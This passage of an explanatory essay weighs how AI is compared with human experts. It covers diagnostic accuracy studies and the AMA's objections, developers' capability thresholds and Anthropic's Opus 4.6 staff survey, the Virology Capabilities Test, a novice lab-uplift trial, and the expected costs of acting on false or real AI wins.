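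*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

of cases. This is higher than *a* only if *a* is below *f*/(*f* + *b*). For a doctor who corrects half of the mistakes and wrongly overrules a tenth of the correct answers, the limit is 83%. An AI that is right 70% of the time improves to 78% with this doctor's help, but one that is right 90% of the time falls to 86%.

The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor working with the 90% system would correct 50 mistakes and introduce 90. Patients would still be better off if the average correction prevented more than 1.8 times as much harm as the average wrong change caused. That could easily be true if the doctor mostly catches missed heart attacks and mostly adds unnecessary blood tests. The doctor can therefore lower accuracy while reducing harm. The opposite is also possible, so studies need to measure harm as well as accuracy.

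Two of the essay's authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), an interview with the lead author, reports that Neal Khosla wrote that Curai's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform people at the core cognitive work of medicine. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania.

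The essay could still be right despite these interests, and it acknowledges serious caveats: most of the evidence comes from simulations, and a few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better. Emanuel told Southwick that unsettled rules on liability and payment are holding back tests in real clinics.

### The doctors' reply

The American Medical Association, the largest association of US physicians, rejected the argument. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the essay, including one in which most patients struggled to get expert help from chatbots (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*).

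Whyte's first objection combines two different problems, the use of simulations and the lack of blinding. Many of these simulations were blinded, and a study of real patients may not be. In a reply included in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to 461 real patient visits in which graders preferred the AI's recommendations to those of the physicians. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which discusses what appears to be the same study, notes that the graders knew which recommendations came from AI. The company behind the AI sponsored the study, and the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low.

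The dispute over chatbots is about who describes the symptoms. In that study, members of the public read a description of someone else's illness, then consulted the AI. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that a reader may turn "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache", which a real patient would not do. They're probably right about that example, but real patients also leave out details they don't know are important. A trial with people seeking help for their own symptoms would be a better test.

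Patient outcomes are the strongest alternative to the essay's measures. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where an AI assistant improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't affect treatment failure, the primary outcome. This is good evidence that better records don't guarantee better health. It is little evidence about AI working alone, because the Kenyan system advised clinicians, who could ignore it.

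The AMA has its own interest in the result because its members' work and income are at stake. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) asked it to draft model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care, and against licensing AI "providers". The AMA has adopted a policy that AI should assist and not make decisions autonomously.

The AMA's argument also goes beyond evidence. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes Whyte calling the practice of medicine "an art" and asking whether performing a diagnostic test really counts as practising it. Asking for blinded trials and patient outcomes is fair because AI could pass or fail such tests. But if medicine is an art that only people can practise, no trial could count in AI's favour. The AMA would be more convincing if it said what result would change its position.

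A better argument for keeping doctors involved rests on responsibility. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, a senior author of the *Science* paper, argue that someone has to accept the risks of a decision and answer for its outcome, however accurate AI becomes. Whether that person has to be a doctor is a legal and ethical question that can't be settled by measuring diagnostic accuracy.

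By the autumn, officials were making broader claims than the researchers. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The AMA and five specialist societies replied that such claims diminish physicians' expertise, according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). An AI may well have read more than any doctor, but that doesn't make its opinion better than every doctor's, and the emergency experiment had compared o1 with two doctors.

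The choice of measure may soon have legal force. Axios reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has discussed assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. Regulators would then have to decide which physicians set the standard and which mistakes should cause a device to fail.

### Human experts as a safety threshold

AI developers also compare their models with experts to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Their safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities in advance and set out what the company will do when a model has them.

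In biology, these thresholds usually concern what AI adds to a person's abilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its "High" level at meaningful help for a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a similar threshold for people with a basic technical background. Neither requires the AI to beat an expert. Developers test models against experts because novices mainly lack expert advice, which a model far below expert level probably can't give.

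For AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI compare models with their own employees. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the question is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Under OpenAI's policy, it is whether a model helps each of the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It is much harder to design a test for either question than for diagnosis, because a job includes choosing what to do, working with colleagues and noticing when a project has gone wrong.

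Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, that the model had reached the top of most automated tests of AI research. On one task, Anthropic treated making code 300 times faster as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and the model made it 427 times faster. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use these tests to rule out the dangerous level of ability, and relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 respondents believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it.

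The reason for the change is sound. Passing a set of short, tidy tasks doesn't show that a model can do a whole job, and a test that every new model passes can't separate safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic had also surveyed staff about the previous model, Opus 4.5, so it didn't invent the method after seeing Opus 4.6's scores.

Still, the model had passed the warning level on the original measures but not on the one that replaced them. There were only 16 respondents, and they worked for the company whose product they were judging. Even if they had been a random sample, up to 17% of similar staff could have disagreed without any of them appearing among the 16. Anthropic made the judgement matter less by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models more capable than Opus 4.5. That was a sensible response to an unclear result, because the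 precaution no longer depended on which measure was right.

### A virology test and the work of a laboratory

The *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has been one of the most influential comparisons of AI with human experts in biology. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about what has gone wrong in virology experiments and cover practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered.

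Both sides scored low partly because each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones and no others. Partial credit would have raised everyone's score and might have changed the size of the AI's lead. But o3 scored about twice as high as people working in their own specialties, so a different scoring rule seems unlikely to have put the experts clearly ahead.

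Companies and public bodies soon used the test. Anthropic included it among the biological tests for Claude Opus 4. The company released the model in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for them. xAI listed the test in its risk framework that year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), backed by more than 30 countries, repeated the finding that a model had outperformed 94% of experts.

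A high score shows that a model can suggest why an experiment failed when someone describes the problem well, but not that a novice could describe the problem, carry out the advice skillfully, obtain the materials or notice a mistake that the AI wasn't told about. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested some of this directly in a preregistered trial. In it, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone.

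The primary outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% managed with AI and 6.6% without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059). The researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

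These results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. They don't rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chance of success at a single task, and they can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory training, which may be the more worrying case.

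### The costs of being wrong

People can act on an AI win that isn't real, or dismiss a real one because some measure still favours humans. Suppose the first mistake costs *F*, the second costs *D*, and the win is real with probability *p*. Acting then has the lower expected cost when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*)

If acting on a false win and ignoring a real one are equally harmful, it makes sense to act when the win is more likely real than not. If ignoring a real win would do 99 times as much harm as acting on a false one, a probability just above 1% that the win is real is enough.

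Both mistakes can kill patients in clinical use. A hospital that replaces its doctors because of a false win gives every later patient worse care. One that rejects a better system leaves patients exposed to avoidable errors, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year by US doctors. Neither harm is obviously larger in general. But a hospital has options between replacing everyone now and doing nothing, because it can usually run the AI alongside its doctors and compare their decisions before relying on it. People also forgive "death by human" more readily than death by machine, as Emanuel told Southwick, so a badly handled failure could delay useful systems.

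With warnings about biological weapons, the two possible errors differ much more in the harm they do. If a developer restricts a model because of a false alarm, some biologists lose a useful assistant until the developer corrects the mistake. If it ignores a real danger, the result could be an irreversible outbreak. Waiting for proof is also less reasonable, because no trial can ethically test whether people would build a weapon. The case for caution is even stronger when a developer releases a model's weights, because it can't recall them.

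False alarms still do harm. They can lead to restrictions that slow vaccine research, and they may make people ignore later warnings. Looking for danger on many measures also produces more false alarms, just as a company with five measures is more likely to find one on which it wins by luck. An early warning therefore justifies quick, reversible steps, such as blocking certain requests and running a better test, more easily than a permanent ban.

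A developer selling an AI to hospitals gains if it beats the experts, so outsiders should be suspicious of a late switch to a measure that makes the AI look better. In a safety test, the same developer may avoid expensive precautions if its model falls short of experts. The suspicious switch there is to a measure that makes the model look less capable.

Which measures deserve the most attention depends on the decision. A hospital considering using AI without doctors should look hardest at the task the AI does worst, because patients will encounter that weakness. An excellent written explanation doesn't compensate for missing a dangerous diagnosis. Someone assessing misuse should look hardest at what the AI does best, because a model that can't do lab work itself may still be dangerous if it gives good advice to a person who can.
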